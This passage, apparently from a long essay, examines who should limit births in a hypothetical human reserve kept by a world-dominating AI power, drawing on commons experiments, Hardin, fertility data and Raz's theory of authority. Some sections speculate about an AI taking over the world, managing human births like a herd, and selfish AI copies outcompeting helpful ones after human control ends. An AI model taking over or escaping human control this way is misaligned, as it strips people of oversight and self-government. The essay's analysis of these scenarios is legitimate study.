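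Ostrom's work is strong evidence that people can manage a fixed endowment by themselves, but weaker evidence that they can manage their own numbers. Sharing 100 gigawatts among 10 million people resembles sharing an irrigation canal. Persuading those people to keep their population from doubling is a different task, and some communities that shared their water fairly for centuries did so by sending children to live elsewhere.

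### Voting on a fine

It is also hard to tell from field studies whether a community keeps its rules because it chose them or because its members are cooperative and would have kept an outsider's rules too. In *Institutions and Behavior*, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) got around this problem by letting a computer overrule some of the votes.

In one experiment, 276 Brown University undergraduates in anonymous groups of four played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with randomly chosen members of their group. Two cooperators earned 50 points each and two defectors 40 each, while a student who defected against a cooperator earned 60 and left the cooperator with 10. Defecting earned more points whatever the other player did, and by the tenth round only about 7% of students cooperated.

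The groups then voted on a fine that would cut the lone defector's 60 points to 48. Under the fine, cooperating is the best reply to someone who cooperates, but defecting is still the best reply to someone who defects, so the fine helps only if people expect each other to respond to it. The computer either counted a group's votes or ignored them and decided at random whether to impose the fine. Each student learned whether the vote had counted. The researchers could therefore compare students who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, but differed in whether their group or the computer had chosen it.

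Among students who had voted for the fine, 82% cooperated in the next round when the vote imposed it and 58% when the computer did. Among those who had voted against it, the figures were 41% and 42%. Dal Bó and colleagues attribute about 55 percentage points of extra cooperation to a voted fine. Of these, about 36 came from the fine itself, 14 from the group having chosen it, and 4 from the kind of students who end up in groups that vote yes. The group's choice clearly mattered, but most of the gain would have occurred whoever imposed the fine.

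A successful vote also reveals that other people support the rule, which might explain the whole gap. To test this, the team ran the experiment again with 148 new students and told them whether at least two of the four had voted yes. Among yes-voters who knew that at least two had, 62.5% cooperated under an imposed fine, far below 82%. By this comparison, the information accounted for only about a fifth of the effect.

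The evidence for this result is weaker than its fame suggests. The 82% comes from 55 students and the 58% from 33. Among yes-voters with high maths scores, the source of the fine made almost no difference (77% against 76%), so the gap came almost entirely from students with lower scores. In the 23 groups with tied votes, the difference over all ten rounds was only 8 points, which could be chance.

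Tyran and Feld (2002), in *Why People Obey the Law*, varied the size of the penalty. Their 102 students at the University of St. Gallen played once, in anonymous groups of three. Each student had 20 points and could put any number into a common account, which paid every member half a point for each point in it. A student who contributed all 20 lost 10 points, while the group as a whole gained 10. The law required everyone to contribute all 20. The fine for breaking it was either mild (4 points), which left cheating profitable, or severe (14 points), which did not. Some students had each rule imposed on them, and others voted on it.

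| Average share of points given | No fine | Mild fine | Severe fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenter decides | 30% | 38% | 93% |
| Group votes | 15–22%, after rejecting a fine | 64% | 96% |

Voting made a large difference to how well the mild fine worked and almost none to how well the severe one did. An AI power that could detect and punish every extra birth would therefore hardly need consent to hold a reserve to its limit. Consent becomes valuable when the rule-maker cannot or does not want to punish harshly, as is usually the case in a community of relatives and neighbours.

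In *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-deterrent*, the version published in 2006, Tyran and Feld again attribute the result to expectations. Students expected the other two in their group to give about 25% of their points if neither had voted for the mild fine and about 95% if both had, and those who expected more gave more. Even students who had voted against the fine gave 68% once it passed. Rejecting a fine may also reduce giving. Members of groups that rejected one gave 19% on average, compared with 30% among students who never had a vote, though that gap could be chance.

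A later paper, *The Democracy Effect*, applies a new statistical method to the Brown data and confirms the effect of voting, but finds none in a second experiment where students worked at a task and nobody's pay depended on anyone else's effort. This suggests that a vote helps when people depend on one another's restraint, as they would in a reserve that shared everything. A vote might have added little on Tikopia, where the burden of a large family fell mostly on its own heirs.

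The most recent test, *Fairness Views, Equal Sharing, and Contributions in Team Production* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), compared groups that voted on whether to join an equal-sharing scheme with groups that had no choice. The voting groups contributed more and accepted the sharing rule more readily. The effect may have been larger among people who began with less egalitarian views, though the researchers treat that finding as exploratory. If it holds, a vote might help win over residents who dislike a birth limit. But a vote does not guarantee obedience. *Breaking the elected rules in a field experiment on forestry resources* (Janssen, Bousquet and colleagues) reports that people broke rules they had elected.

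### A firewood quota in Colombia

Supporters of internal limits also claim that outside rules can weaken the restraint people already have, an effect economists call crowding out. In a much-cited example from Switzerland, residents were about twice as willing to accept a nuclear waste site out of public spirit as they were when offered compensation.

Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (1999), in *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, looked for crowding out among people who live with a shared resource. In 1998 they ran a game with 112 villagers in three rural areas of Colombia. The players relied on nearby forests or mangroves, generally knew each other well and mostly had fewer than six years of schooling. In groups of eight, each player chose to spend zero to eight months a year gathering firewood, knowing that gathering would spoil the water for everybody. A group did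 best if each member chose one month. Eight purely selfish players would settle on six months each and earn 24% of the possible total. Without rules or conversation, the villagers averaged about 4.4 months, which showed some restraint.

After eight to eleven rounds, the researchers changed the game. Nine groups could now talk for three minutes between rounds. The other five still could not talk and now faced a government quota of one month, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection each round and a penalty of 100 points for every month over the quota. The penalty was too weak to make a selfish player obey the quota, but it should have made even that player gather a little less.

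In the first round under the quota, average gathering dropped below two months. It then climbed as players learned how little they risked, and over the last three rounds in the comparison it averaged 4.1 months, no different from before the quota. Cardenas and colleagues measured restraint as the gap between what a player chose and what would have earned that player the most, given the others' choices. The gap fell from 3.5 months just before the quota to 1.7 at the end, so the weak penalty had reduced the villagers' goodwill without a lasting cut in gathering. The groups that talked reduced their gathering to 3.5 months, stayed there, and earned about 27% more than they had without talking.

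The study has two weaknesses. First, one of the five regulated groups held back more under the quota than before, while the other four held back less. That group ended up earning 641 points a round, against 296 in the other four, and with so few groups, one exception weakens the finding. Second, no group voted on the quota. The study compared groups that had a weak rule and could not talk with groups that could talk but had no rule, so the benefit may have come from talking rather than from setting their own limit.

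Abatayo and Lynham (2016), in *Endogenous vs. exogenous regulations in the commons*, separated the effect of choosing a rule from the effect of the rule itself by comparing groups that chose a regulation with groups that had the same regulation imposed on them. People took as much from the common stock under a chosen rule as under an imposed one. This is the most direct evidence against the claim that outsiders' rules crowd out restraint, and supporters of internal limits need to answer it.

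Where crowding out does happen, it may be partial. *The Interaction of Legal and Social Norm Enforcement* (2010) found in an experiment that legal penalties replaced some informal punishment, but mild laws still left people better off, with more compliance and lower enforcement costs. In a decision experiment with farmers in rural Colombia, Moros, Vélez and colleagues (2022) introduced payments for conservation. After the payments ended, contributions did not fall below their earlier level. The farmers' own motives evidently survived, though payments are gentler than quotas.

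A better argument for chosen rules may be that they need less punishment. Marcin, Robalo and Tausch studied groups in which a third party could punish members. People responded more strongly to punishment when their group had chosen the arrangement, so milder penalties produced the same cooperation. Punishers were harsher under an imposed arrangement, and the groups did equally well overall. A reserve with an outside limit might therefore keep its population as steady as one that set its own, but more families would have suffered under the outside limit.

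### Why a chosen limit might hold

Supporters usually mention local knowledge first. Villagers know which spring dries up in August and whose fields can feed another child. Tyran and Feld cite a survey by the economist Pranab Bardhan of 48 irrigation systems in India, where farmers kept the channels in better repair when they thought that most of them had shaped the rules. The experiments cannot test the effect of local knowledge, because the researchers wrote the rules. Local knowledge is also the reason that applies least well to a human reserve, since an AI power able to take over the world would probably know more about the reserve's soil than the residents did. Residents would still know better what they could bear to give up, although a patient AI could ask them.

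Mutual monitoring is more promising. Neighbours notice a pregnancy without any inspector, and their opinion may matter more to the couple than an official's. An outside power could watch far more closely, but the neighbours might then stop watching. Cardenas and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that outside control shifts responsibility from everyone else to the agency. Neighbourly pressure can weaken too. *Why people follow rules*, a 2025 set of experiments, suggests that violations become more socially acceptable as they become more common, so the custom of stopping at four children is at risk once a few respected families have a fifth.

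People may also accept a sacrifice because they chose it. This is the reason with laboratory support, and the Brown and St. Gallen results are the strongest evidence for it. But the students in those experiments gave up only a few dollars, while someone who keeps to a birth limit may give up a wanted child. No experiment has tested a sacrifice close to that size.

The remaining argument for self-set limits is that residents can revise them. In *Reformulating the Commons*, Ostrom criticises the standard theory of shared resources for assuming that users cannot change their institutions. A reserve would need to change its limit often, as its crops improve or its births fall. Residents who set their own limit can change it as soon as they agree, while they would have to petition to change one set by outsiders. However, they could also raise their own limit when the harvest has not improved,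 for example because an election is near.

### Short games, small groups and later generations

A session at Brown lasted little more than half an hour and one in Colombia about two hours, but a birth limit has to work for centuries. Dal Bó and colleagues found that the effect of the vote on yes-voters was still about 26 points in the last of ten rounds, but ten rounds are weak evidence about ten years. The best reply is to combine the experiments, which isolate the effect of choosing a rule, with Ostrom's cases, which cannot isolate it but lasted for generations. The two kinds of evidence mostly agree, which gives some support to self-chosen limits, though Abatayo and Lynham's result does not fit.

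Short games also leave out the tedium of self-government, which a recent experiment included. In *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation*, Salahshour, Shabani and colleagues (2026) had 76 groups of five play online for 25 rounds. Each player received 10 units a round and could put some into a pool that the researchers doubled. In some groups, everyone got an equal share of the pool. In the others, members voted each round on whether to give the proceeds to high contributors, low contributors or everyone equally, and a vote cost 0, 1 or 3 units.

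In the experiment, contributions averaged 3.9 units without voting, 7.0 with free votes, 6.4 when a vote cost 1 unit and 5.1 when it cost 3. Voting helped even at the highest price, but the groups without a vote also had no way of rewarding contributors, so choice alone does not explain the gain. Abstention rose from 2% with free votes to 27% when a vote cost 1 unit and 40% when it cost 3. At the highest price, abstainers got back more than active voters in the same round, and others learned to copy them. Participants' accounts of how they had voted also became less accurate as the price rose, so they may not have noticed how few people were keeping the system going. A reserve's population council would likewise need people to give time and patience for decades when they could stay at home and enjoy the same benefits.

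The groups in all these studies had between three and eight members, and Dal Bó and colleagues say it is unclear how far their result applies to a state or a nation. In a group of three, if the other two are equally likely to vote either way, a member's vote decides the outcome half the time, but among ten million people it almost never does. Whether the effect holds at that scale depends on its cause. If people cooperate because they learn that most others support the rule, as Tyran and Feld believe, a referendum with a big majority should work as well as a vote in a small group, perhaps better, since large populations cannot talk things over face to face. If they cooperate because they chose the rule themselves, as the second round of experiments at Brown suggests, the effect should weaken as each vote counts for less. In that case, supporters could use Ostrom's nested tiers and let communities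 of a few hundred or a few thousand vote on their own allowances, although somebody would still have to divide up the total.

People born later did not vote for the limit. Langenbach and Tausch (2017), in *Inherited Institutions*, reproduced this situation in the laboratory. A first generation of participants either voted on whether to have a system of sanctions or had the matter settled at random, and a second generation inherited the outcome. The first generation cooperated more under sanctions they had chosen than under the same sanctions imposed at random. The second generation showed no such benefit, but cooperated slightly less when it had inherited a vote against sanctions. If this carries over to a reserve, a founding vote will increase goodwill for perhaps thirty years, and after that residents will treat the limit much like any other rule that somebody else made.

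The obvious remedy is to vote again, and Ostrom's third principle in effect requires this, because it gives the people now living under the rules the right to change them. But each new vote risks abstentions, and a defeat could leave people less cooperative than if no vote had been held.

The experiment may also underestimate how well inherited rules hold. Langenbach and Tausch told the second generation nothing about how well the first had cooperated, whereas real children grow up watching their parents keep or break a rule. Such an upbringing may bind people more firmly than a vote does. On Tikopia, the chiefs reinforced it with yearly speeches, but the island's old restraints still did not last long after the mission arrived.

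## The case for limits set by an outside power

Tikopia's chiefs gave speeches every year praising a steady population, but the population still grew quickly once the mission had undone the customs behind those speeches. Garrett Hardin would probably have expected this. He thought that restraint based on conscience dies out, because people without it leave more descendants. If he was right, a reserve needs somebody who can make its residents comply. Supporters of an outside power add that an outsider could enforce a limit more fairly than neighbours would, and might also judge the right number better.

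### Hardin on conscience

Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) calls for government limits on births. Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello (2019) point out in *Retrospectives* that the article is mainly about population growth and uses its famous overgrazed pasture only as an illustration. The economists who borrowed its title mostly ignored that demand.

Hardin thought it was useless to ask people to have fewer children for the common good, because those who ignored the appeal would have more children than those who followed it. If children take after their parents, each generation would then contain a larger share of people who ignore it. The argument holds whether children inherit the tendency genetically or learn it at home. In 1960 Hardin had argued similarly about species, saying that if two populations live in the same place in the same way and one multiplies even slightly faster,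 it eventually replaces the other.

Suppose the reserve of 10 million people on 100 gigawatts asks every couple to stop at two children. Of the residents, 99% comply, and the other 1%, or 100,000 people, have three children per couple. Assume that all children survive, marry within their own group and have as many children as their parents did.

| Generation | Two-child group | Three-child group | Three-child share | Power per head |
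|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 million | 0.1 million | 1% | 10 kW |
| 5 | 9.9 million | 0.8 million | 7% | 9.4 kW |
| 10 | 9.9 million | 5.8 million | 37% | 6.4 kW |
| 15 | 9.9 million | 43.8 million | 82% | 1.9 kW |
| 20 | 9.9 million | 333 million | 97% | 290 W |

The appeal to limit family size appears to work for the first five generations, or 150 years. By generation 12, the three-child group is a majority, and by generation 20, hardly anyone in the reserve descends from the people who followed the appeal.

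Hardin allowed one exception. If every family had to live on its own resources, and the children of improvident parents starved, large families would suffer the consequences themselves and the public would have no reason to interfere. He thought the welfare state had ruled this out. Tikopia came fairly close to the exception, because a large family divided its own orchards. A reserve that gave every resident an equal share of its energy would be much more like Hardin's shared pasture.

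### Births since 1968

When Hardin wrote, women worldwide were having about five children each. IISD, a research institute, reports a global rate of 2.3 children per woman in the UN's 2024 revision, down from 3.3 in 1990. More than half of all countries are below 2.1, roughly the rate that keeps a population's size steady where few children die. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the probability that world population will peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. In its press release, the United Nations (2024) expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

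The economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, who think the world is already below replacement, expect the population to peak much sooner, in 2056 (Aris, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, 2026). They expect only 9 billion people at the peak, according to a Chinese news report (红星新闻, *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年*, 2026). They found fertility still trending downwards in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of levelling off in any of them.

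Most of this happened without binding limits on family size, which is strong evidence against Hardin's claim that "freedom to breed will bring ruin to all". It is weaker evidence against his argument about conscience, because people mostly had smaller families because children had become expensive, women had other things to do and contraception worked, rather than out of duty to the planet. Selection could still favour whatever makes some people want large families. Contraception may strengthen that selection, because the number of children people have now depends more on the number they want.

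### Inherited family size

Collins and Page (2018) built a forecast on this idea in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*. If half of all mothers have one child and the other half have three, the average mother has two children. But three-quarters of the children grow up in three-child families, so the average child comes from a family with 2.5 children. If 30% of that half-child difference passes to the next generation, its mothers will average 2.15 children.

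In the UN's population model, fertility settles around a long-run average after a country's birth rate has fallen. Collins and Page replaced that average with the effect of heritable differences in family size. With a heritability of 0.3 and the spread of family sizes they assumed, fertility in countries whose birth rate has fallen rises by about 0.05 children per woman every five years. This raises projected world fertility in 2095–2100 from 1.82 to 2.21 children per woman, and the projected population in 2100 from 11.3 billion to 12.4 billion. They estimated that world population has less than a 5% chance of stabilising this century.

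So far their forecast looks poor. It predicts that fertility will recover in rich countries, but Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find no recovery there. The link between parents' and children's family sizes is also rather weak. In *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries*, each extra sibling is associated with about 4% more children, so somebody with two more siblings than average would have perhaps 1.9 children where others have 1.8. In France, according to *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?*, the link weakened by half between women born in the late 1920s and women born in the 1960s. But Vogl, in *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition*, studied 40 developing countries and found that the link breaks down when fertility starts to fall, then strengthens as the fall continues.

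Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Research Note*, explain how the population can shrink even if one group keeps having large families. Let *F* be the average number of daughters per woman in the large-family group, and *p* the share of those daughters who go on to have large families themselves. If nobody joins from outside, the group grows only if *p* × *F* is greater than 1. In the example above, *F* is 1.5 and *p* is 1. If only 60% of the daughters went on to have large families, *p* × *F* would be 0.9 and the group would slowly disappear. The reserve's population would then level off at about 10.5 million without any enforcement.

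The paper also includes a case in which people switch between groups in both directions. Women in the large-family group have 1.2 daughters on average, and the others have 0.33. Eighty per cent of children from large-family homes stay in that group, and 25% of the other children join it. The population shrinks by about 1.3% per generation, but it would grow by 0.7% per generation if 82% stayed instead of 80%.

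Fertility trends point to decline. Arenberg and colleagues studied 48 mostly developing countries, which have nearly 45% of the world's people, and found that the number of births women had by age 30 was falling in all but two. In India, fertility fell in all 16 groups of women they defined by region, religion, schooling and urban or rural residence. Religious Americans have more children than other Americans, but the number fell by about a fifth in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s.

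Galiani and Sosa (2025), in *Composition Beats Collapse*, reach the opposite conclusion with a model in which parents choose how many children to have and how hard to work at passing on their traditions. High-fertility groups whose children stay in the group become a larger share of the population, until the population as a whole grows. Their world simulation is fitted to present-day data and covers ten generations, so it depends on differences between groups lasting about 250 years. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* describes another model by Kolk and colleagues, in which low fertility lasts only if people keep inventing new ways of life that favour small families.

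The models differ mainly in how many children keep their parents' habits, and nobody can measure that for the year 2300. A group with six surviving children per couple grows if just over a third of them stay. The Amish in the United States have about six children per couple, and well over half of them stay. Hardin's argument therefore fails as a forecast for the next fifty years, but planners of a reserve meant to last five hundred years should not ignore it.

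### Coercion that people agree to

Even if Hardin was right about conscience, his remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by a majority of the people affected, not an outside ruler. He compared this to taxes, which people grumble about but support because voluntary taxes would reward those who refused to pay. A birth limit that residents passed and enforced on themselves would fit his proposal.

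Hardin's critics say that he overlooked how often communities govern their own commons. Frischmann and colleagues think he confused a resource open to everybody with a commons that its users govern. *Indigenous Peoples, Political Economists and the Tragedy of the Commons* adds that he slid from bounded commons, such as a tribe's territory, to boundless ones, such as the ocean. He eventually accepted that managed commons existed, but thought their rules were moral norms that stop working above a certain population. That last point still matters for a reserve of ten million people, which is far larger than any village.

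The best argument for an outside power is probably that electoral politics could keep residents from enforcing their own law. Suppose a reserve has a binding limit but exempts a religious minority whose votes a coalition needs. As the minority grows, its votes matter more, and repealing the exemption gets harder every decade. A power that does not stand for election would not need those votes. Many countries let central banks rather than politicians set interest rates for the same reason, although a parliament can still change a central bank's mandate.

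### An enforcer without relatives

Local enforcement also tends to favour people with local power. On Tikopia, poorer families more often told their sons to stay single, and the chiefs did not go hungry in the famine. Local officials may also have to decide whether to fine their own relatives. An AI power would have no relatives, land disputes or rank to protect in the community, so it could apply one rule to everybody.

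People have sometimes hired outsiders for this reason. From the late twelfth century, many Italian cities brought in a chief magistrate, the *podestà*, from another city because rival families would not trust each other with the job. The economic historian Avner Greif describes how Genoa barred its podestà from marrying locally, buying property or doing business there. The podestà was impartial between the families because he was an outsider, but he still had to answer to the city that had hired him. He usually served a year or less, and the city examined his conduct before he left, whereas nobody could examine an AI power in that way, let alone dismiss it.

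One rule for all can also affect people very unequally. In 1964 the economist Kenneth Boulding proposed giving each young woman a certificate for 2.2 children, which she could use or sell. Each woman would start with the same allowance, but poor women would have more reason to sell. Frischmann and colleagues note that Hardin's essay never considered such a tradable right.

An outsider with no relatives in the community may still be prejudiced. Frischmann and colleagues note that Hardin, who wanted governments to control births, also signed a 1994 statement on average differences in intelligence between racial and ethnic groups. A population office could be staffed by people with views about whose children the world needs. China's one-child policy, with its forced abortions and sterilisations, is the usual example of how abusive enforcement can become. An AI might be free of human prejudice,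 but residents would have to trust that it was.

### Raz on when a power has authority

The philosopher Joseph Raz gave an account of how an outsider could have a right to rule. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that authority exists to serve the people under it. They have reasons for acting whether or not anyone gives them orders. A power normally has authority over them if they would act better on those reasons by treating its orders as binding than by working everything out for themselves. Raz called this the normal justification thesis.

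Raz makes two other claims about authority. An authority should base its orders on the reasons that already apply to its subjects, and its orders then replace the subjects' own weighing of those reasons. In his example, two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator gain nothing if each accepts the ruling only when it seems right.

A birth limit can pass this test. Residents have reason to leave enough energy for their neighbours' children, but a couple cannot tell whether the reserve has enough for their third child without knowing how many children millions of other couples intend to have. An AI with a complete census and good forecasts could tell them. If they would do better by their neighbours by following its limit than by guessing, then on Raz's account the limit binds them, even if nobody has voted for it.

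On Raz's account, though, a power may be entitled to settle how much energy the reserve can safely use without being entitled to settle anything else. He also held, and explained more fully in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), that a power has no authority over matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. A perfect matchmaker might choose better spouses than people choose for themselves, but few would accept that it had the authority to order them to marry.

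Having children looks like a similar case, because it shapes the parents' whole lives and Raz thought that people should be, in part, authors of their own lives. But a marriage to the wrong person mostly harms the couple, while a fifth child on a fixed endowment leaves less for everyone else's children. Whether to have children, when, and with whom therefore seem to fall under the exception, while the limit on the reserve's total population does not. Private decisions determine that total, however, so when too many couples want a third child, their choices conflict with the limit, and Raz's theory does not settle which should give way.

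The philosopher Stephen Darwall objected to the thesis itself. You may have excellent reason to follow all your financial adviser's advice, but that does not entitle the adviser to demand obedience. If Darwall is right, knowing the best population limit would make an AI a very good adviser but would not entitle it to impose that limit.

Raz added that subjects must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, because otherwise they would follow a legitimate one only by luck. An AI power might find this condition hard to meet, since residents would need good grounds for believing that it bases its limit on their reasons and not its own.

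### Lords who wanted more farmers

Rulers often have their own reasons for caring about population, and these can conflict with parents' reasons. The historian Fabian Drixler describes one such conflict in *Mabiki* (2013), a book on infanticide in eastern Japan. The title is the word for thinning rice seedlings, which villagers also used for killing newborns. In parts of eighteenth-century Japan, under the Tokugawa shoguns, couples raised only two or three children. Drixler argues that these parents believed they were acting responsibly because they were protecting the children they had chosen to keep.

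The lords who governed the domains wanted more births because they lived on a harvest tax, and fields went out of cultivation as villages shrank. Some domains made villages report pregnancies, investigated stillbirths and paid parents to raise more children. They also circulated pictures depicting women who killed infants as demons. Population growth resumed in the nineteenth century, and by 1925 women in the same region were having nearly six children each, although raising four had once seemed excessive. Moral beliefs and the rural economy were changing over the same period, so it is hard to say how much the policing contributed.

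Most people today would side with the lords against infanticide. But the lords opposed it partly because they needed taxpayers, and they probably would not have pressed for more children if extra farmers had cost them money. The villagers wanted small families and the ruler wanted more farmers, so they would have disagreed about how large the population should be however skilled or impartial the ruler was.

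An AI power could easily favour fewer people instead. If it had no use for human labour, each additional resident would only use up resources, though perhaps very few. One speculative idea that circulates online is that an AI might keep a small human population as insurance, to repair its systems after a disaster that no machine foresaw, and control their births as a farmer controls a herd's. But people managed into perfect obedience may lose the ability to improvise, which was the reason to keep them.

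In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a less selfish reason for restricting reproduction. He worried that competition among future minds would favour those that devote everything to copying themselves, until nothing that people value was left. He argued that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changes which kinds of being reproduce most. That would require what he calls a singleton, a single decision-maker at the top of the world order, and a superintelligent AI is one candidate. Bostrom does not predict that an AI will limit human births, but his argument is Hardin's on a larger scale, and it gives even a well-meaning AI a motive to do so.

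### How long a promise lasts

Residents who accepted an outside limit would depend on the outside power to keep supplying the endowment and to keep the limit fair. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models when AI systems continue to benefit people. In the model, AI systems compete to copy themselves, and some help people with resources they could have used for copying. Related systems share weights and data centres, so a single fault can disable them all at once, and people can then choose which systems to restore.

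Helping people can make a family of copied systems grow faster, even if none of them cares about people. In an example with invented numbers, a selfish copy leaves two successors in an ordinary period and a helpful one leaves 1.5. One period in ten brings a shared failure, after which people restore the helpful copies, one for one, and abandon the others. The first failure wipes out a family of purely selfish copies. A family of purely helpful copies grows by about 44% per period in the long run. The fastest-growing family is 40% helpful and grows by about 55%.

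If half of the selfish copies can recover without human help, the fastest-growing family contains no helpful copies. With these numbers, this happens once about 31% of the selfish copies can recover on their own. Lo and Zhao prove that such a threshold exists. They also show that a growing AI population can have the same effect by spreading a limited supply of human help too thinly.

People can also fail to check which systems deserve restoring. Checking takes effort while everybody enjoys the benefits, so natural selection favours people who leave it to others. AI systems might also help too little, for example by remaining 40% helpful when the human population needs 60% to avoid decline.

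In the model, AI systems that cannot restore themselves at all cannot drive human numbers to zero, because a shrinking human population weakens them too. A reserve would probably lack this protection, since its residents would live on an endowment from the AI and maintain nothing the AI needs. Lo and Zhao also find that when people make AI helpful by controlling it, the helpfulness tends to erode once the control ends, so a reserve could not rely on good behaviour that developers had enforced a century earlier.

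All of this assumes competition among many AI systems. A single AI with no rivals would face no such selection and could keep a promise for as long as it wanted to. Lo and Zhao's model does not cover whether it would want to, and the residents could do little if it changed its mind.

A broken promise could also leave the reserve less able to govern itself than it was at the start. After several generations under an outside limit, residents might have no census of their own, no courts used to hearing cases about the limit and no custom of stopping at two children. If the outside power then lost interest and stopped enforcing the limit, residents would have to rebuild their own restraints while the population was already growing.

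## Fixed land from outside, numbers decided inside

When authority is divided, the outside power fixes the reserve's endowment once and protects it, and the residents decide how many of them will live on it. This is a much smaller job for the outside power than setting a birth limit. The residents would keep running their own census and courts, so they would not have to rebuild them if the outside power lost interest.

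Part of the appeal of a fixed allotment is that everyone knows how much land there is. Residents can debate whether to be many people living modestly or fewer living well, and their choice doesn't change how much land the outside power gives up. An AI with only slight goodwill might prefer this arrangement too, because it would have little reason to monitor how many children people have.

The split also fits Raz's account of authority fairly well. Raz's theory does not settle how to resolve conflicts between couples' choices and a limit on the whole population. Under divided authority, the residents decide, and they may get it wrong.

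Supporters can apply Hardin's exception for families that live on their own resources to a whole community with a fixed endowment. But the exception does not cover individual families within it unless the community also divides the endowment among them, as with Tikopia's family land. Without that division, the residents would still need their own population limit.

### What the outside power still decides

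The reserve's boundary has to be settled before its residents can set a population limit. If the outside power takes back 10 of the reserve's 100 gigawatts, there is room for a million fewer people at 10 kilowatts each. If it adds energy whenever residents feel crowded, the endowment is no longer fixed. The quality of the land matters as much as its size, since the outside power could provide the promised acreage but choose the worst land.

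Emigration can also keep a reserve's population level. A reserve of 10 million that grows by 1% a year gains 100,000 people in the first year. If that many can leave each year, nobody has to limit births, but the population starts to grow again if they are stopped from leaving. Whoever controls exit can therefore set the population without any rule on births, and a community that has relied on emigration will have no customs for limiting births when emigration stops.

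Trade can let a reserve support more people, but it also makes the reserve dependent on its supplier. Suppose residents use 2 kilowatts each, half of it to grow food. A crop grown from imported seed that needs half as much energy would cut the total to 1.5 kilowatts, so 100 gigawatts could support about 67 million people instead of 50 million. If the population grew to that size and the outside power then stopped supplying the seed, the reserve would have about 17 million more people than it could support at the same standard of living.

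An outside power could use medicine to double a reserve's population without anybody having a larger family. In a population of steady size, the number of people equals the number of births a year multiplied by the average length of life. With 125,000 births a year and lives of 80 years, a reserve holds 10 million people. If an AI's medicine extended lives to 160 years, the same number of births would eventually produce 20 million. To stay at 10 million, the residents would have to halve their births, so one generation would average about one child per couple.

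The outside power also decides which methods of limiting numbers it will tolerate. Few people would want it to permit infanticide or forced sterilisation. But if it bans a method that has been holding numbers down and residents have no replacement, the population grows, as happened on Tikopia when the mission stopped affairs among the unmarried. A power that bans the old methods ought at least to supply contraception before the ban takes effect.

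### When the harvest fails

Emergency relief is the hardest of these decisions. Suppose a reserve usually harvests enough to feed 12 million people for a year, but only 8 million in one year out of ten, on average. A population of 8 million or fewer always has enough food. At 10 million, a bad year leaves the reserve short of a year's food for 2 million people. If everybody shares equally, they all live on four-fifths of what they need, but if they don't, many die.

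If the outside power always makes up any food shortfall, residents have no reason to stop their population growing at 10 million, or at 12 million. If it reaches 20 million, the power will send 8 million rations in a normal year and 12 million in a bad one. The community still has the right to set its own limit, but residents no longer benefit from keeping to it.

If the power never helps, residents still have a reason to limit their numbers, but people starve in the first bad year, including those who had small families and children who had no say. A threat to withhold help is also hard to believe. A power that keeps a reserve out of goodwill will probably not let it starve, and the residents know this, so the threat does not make them careful. The economist James Buchanan called this problem the Samaritan's dilemma in 1975.

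One remedy is for the outside power to fill a fixed store once, for example with 4 million rations in the same reserve, and let the residents manage it.

| Population | Spare rations in a normal year | Shortfall in a bad year | Bad years in a row a full store covers | Normal years to refill it from empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 4 million | none | no need | 1 |
| 10 million | 2 million | 2 million | 2 | 2 |
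| 11 million | 1 million | 3 million | 1.3 | 4 |
| 12 million | none | 4 million | 1 | never |

The food store protects people without rewarding growth, because each additional resident makes it run out sooner and refill more slowly. Residents can see this years before anybody goes hungry. At a population of 11 million, one bad year uses three-quarters of the store, and there is about one chance in five that another will come before the store has refilled enough to cover it. But a long enough run of bad years will empty any store, and then the outside power must again choose between letting people go hungry and rewarding growth.

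The outside power could also tie relief to conditions, such as a lower birth rate for the next twenty years. This is the weakest of the three remedies. Starving people will accept almost any terms, so the outside power would in effect set the birth limit that divided authority was supposed to leave to the residents. If the residents broke their promise, it would also have to withhold food in the next famine, which it was unwilling to do in this one. Conditions work better if both sides agree on them in a good year and if they concern food rather than births. The outside power could promise, for instance, a set number of rations in any bad year, whatever the population. Residents who let their numbers grow would then have to divide the same relief among more people.

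With insurance, the residents pay in advance and the outside power owes them the food. In this example a fair premium, collected only in normal years, is (*N* − 8)/9 million rations a year, where *N* is the population in millions. At 10 million people that is about 222,000 rations, or 2% of what the residents eat. The premium grows with the population, so people pay for larger numbers every normal year, not only in a disaster. The residents must feed themselves and pay the premium from a harvest of 12 million rations, so they can insure at most 11.6 million people, the number the average harvest will feed. Without a store or insurance, the largest safe population is the number the worst harvest will feed.

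Insurance also obliges the insurer to provide relief that would otherwise be a favour. But a reserve would probably have to buy its insurance from the power that rules it, and no court could make that power pay. A store inside the boundary is safer, although the ruling power could seize it. Using both is probably sensible, with the store for ordinary bad years and insurance for rare long ones. Neither would help a community that ignored the premium and the empty store and grew past 12 million.

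### More land for the Gilbert Islands

Britain tried giving more land to the crowded people of the Gilbert and Ellice Islands, small atolls in the central Pacific that are now Kiribati and Tuvalu. Barrie Macdonald's history of the two countries, *Cinderellas of the Empire* (1982), puts their total land area at no more than 300 square kilometres. Harry Maude, a young colonial official trained in anthropology, conducted the colony's first systematic census in 1931 and found that the populations of most islands were growing again after a decline in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

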